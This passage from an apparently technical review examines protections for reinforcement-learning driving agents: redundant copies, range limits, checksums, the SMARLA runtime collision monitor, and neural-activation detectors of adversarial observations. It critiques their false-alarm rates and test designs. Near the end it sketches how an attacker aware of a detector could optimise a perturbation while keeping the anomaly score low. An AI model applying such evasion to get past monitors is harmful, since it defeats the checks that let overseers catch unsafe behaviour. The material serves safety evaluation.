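Redundant computation covers both. Two copies of the network reveal an error when they disagree, and three can correct it by majority vote. The difficulty is the extra computation. Chen, Li and Pattabiraman cite an estimate that a car has to process each image within 33 milliseconds, and note that one object detector takes 25.5. Running that detector twice in sequence would take 51 milliseconds, so the car would need a second processor.

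Identical copies also fail together when the same cause produces the error in each of them. The table is inferred from how each measure works, not from an experiment.

| Disturbance | Range limits | Checksum on each layer | Three identical copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong neuron value in one copy | If it is out of range | Detected, unless very small | Outvoted |
| Weight damaged in one copy's memory | If it pushes values out of range | Detected, unless very small | Outvoted |
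| Weights file damaged before loading | If it pushes values out of range | Only if the sums come from the intact file | Missed |
| Perturbed or late camera image | Mostly missed | Missed | Missed |
| Wrong camera height in the code | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Bug in the training program | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The triple tables that Slooff and colleagues built for Q-learning had the same weakness and did not stop a wrong reward. Copies that differ in design or use different sensors share fewer causes of failure, but they cost more to develop. They may also be vulnerable to the same adversarial perturbations, because attackers already use substitute networks to prepare attacks on the real one.

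### Predicting a collision from the agent's own estimates

A runtime monitor checks the agent while it drives and raises an alarm when a failure seems likely. In *SMARLA*, Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023) built one for RL agents that choose from a fixed list of actions by comparing the actions' Q-values. Like STARLA, it groups situations by the agent's rounded Q-values. A random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees, then estimates the probability of a collision from the groups encountered so far in the drive. The monitor raises an alarm when the upper end of the 95 per cent interval for this probability exceeds one half.

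One of the agents drove on a simulated three-lane motorway and chose among five actions. Zolfagharian and colleagues trained its monitor on 4,000 drives, 222 of which ended in a collision, and tested it on another 1,000. The monitor predicted 40 of the 59 collisions in the test (68 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 55 to 78 per cent). It also raised false alarms in 46 safe drives, about 5 per cent of them.

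More than half of the alarms were false. The paper reports a precision of about 97 per cent, but this figure averages the precision for safe and unsafe drives, weighted by the number of each, and 94 per cent of the drives were safe. On the two simpler tasks from the STARLA experiments, the monitor predicted every violation with at most 11 false alarms.

On the motorway, warnings came an average of three steps before the collision, and the shortest came one step before. Three steps last three seconds if the agent makes one decision per second. A car at 25 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs five seconds to stop, so the warning would often give it time to slow down or change lane but not to stop. At ten decisions per second, three steps would be too short for almost any response. Counting how often the drive visited each group lengthened the average warning to four steps but raised the number of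 false alarms to 67.

Zolfagharian and colleagues let every drive continue after the alarm, so they did not measure how many collisions a response would have prevented. They also injected no attacks or faults. An altered observation would change the Q-values the monitor relies on, but these tests do not show whether that would trigger or suppress an alarm. An imitation-trained agent normally has no Q-values, so it would need a different monitor.

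### Detecting altered observations

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, in *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, looked inside the network for signs of an attack. Their agent, trained with PPO, also drove on a simulated motorway and chose among five actions. Three attacks used PGD to make it brake constantly, accelerate constantly or keep changing lanes.

The detector scores how unusual the outputs of the network's two layers of 256 neurons are. Pintor and colleagues trained 11 types of detector using only 500 samples of normal driving. At the largest perturbation, eight types reached an AUC of 1.00 on all three attacks. AUC is the probability that a random attacked sample scores higher than a random normal one.

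One detector was then connected to the agent, with its threshold set to flag 10 per cent of normal samples. Each drive ended at the first alarm, as if the car had stopped in the emergency lane. The crash rate under attack fell clearly.

This threshold could make the car almost unusable. A drive lasts up to 40 steps, and if each step had an independent 10 per cent chance of a false alarm, 1 − 0.9⁴⁰ ≈ 98.5 per cent of full-length normal drives would end in an unnecessary stop. The real share would be lower because successive steps resemble each other, but it could still be large. Under the same assumption of independence, even a false alarm rate of 0.1 per cent per step would stop about 4 per cent of full-length drives. Some of the reduction in crashes may also come from stops unrelated to the attack. The experiment also leaves out the need for a real car to reach the emergency lane before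 stopping.

The attacks were new to the detector, but Pintor and colleagues did not design them to evade it. An attacker who knows the detector could look for a perturbation that produces the harmful action and also keeps the score low:

loss for the target action + λ · anomaly score

where λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detectors for image classifiers, so a test without such an attack says little about a determined opponent.

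### One measure against both attacks and faults

None of these studies repeats both attacks and internal faults with and without the same protective measure. The closest is a small test of IGCARL with random noise, which resembles a poor sensor more than an attack. At ε = 0.05, the noise changed IGCARL's action by no more than 0.15, while DARRL's action sometimes changed by more than 0.2. The test measured only the change in action, not collisions.

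That measure can be misleading. TD3 was the steadiest baseline when the researchers perturbed its observations along the gradient, but it crashed in 76.5 per cent of drives when the trained adversary attacked with ε = 0.05.

A detector that monitors neuron outputs could plausibly catch both attacks and faults, because an overwritten neuron may produce outputs as unusual as those caused by an attacked observation. Checks on the agent's output also apply whatever the cause. The GPS rules that overrode the effect of steering patches would respond the same way to waypoints shifted by a flipped bit.

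The Florence campaign would suit a direct test of range limits, because it already applies both attacks and faults to one agent, though that agent was trained by imitation. A tester could add the limits to the network and repeat every run. They would probably help most against the injected neuron values of up to ±10,000, which made the car crash in all 20 drives. They might do nothing against BIM, which can mislead the network without pushing any neuron outside its normal range.
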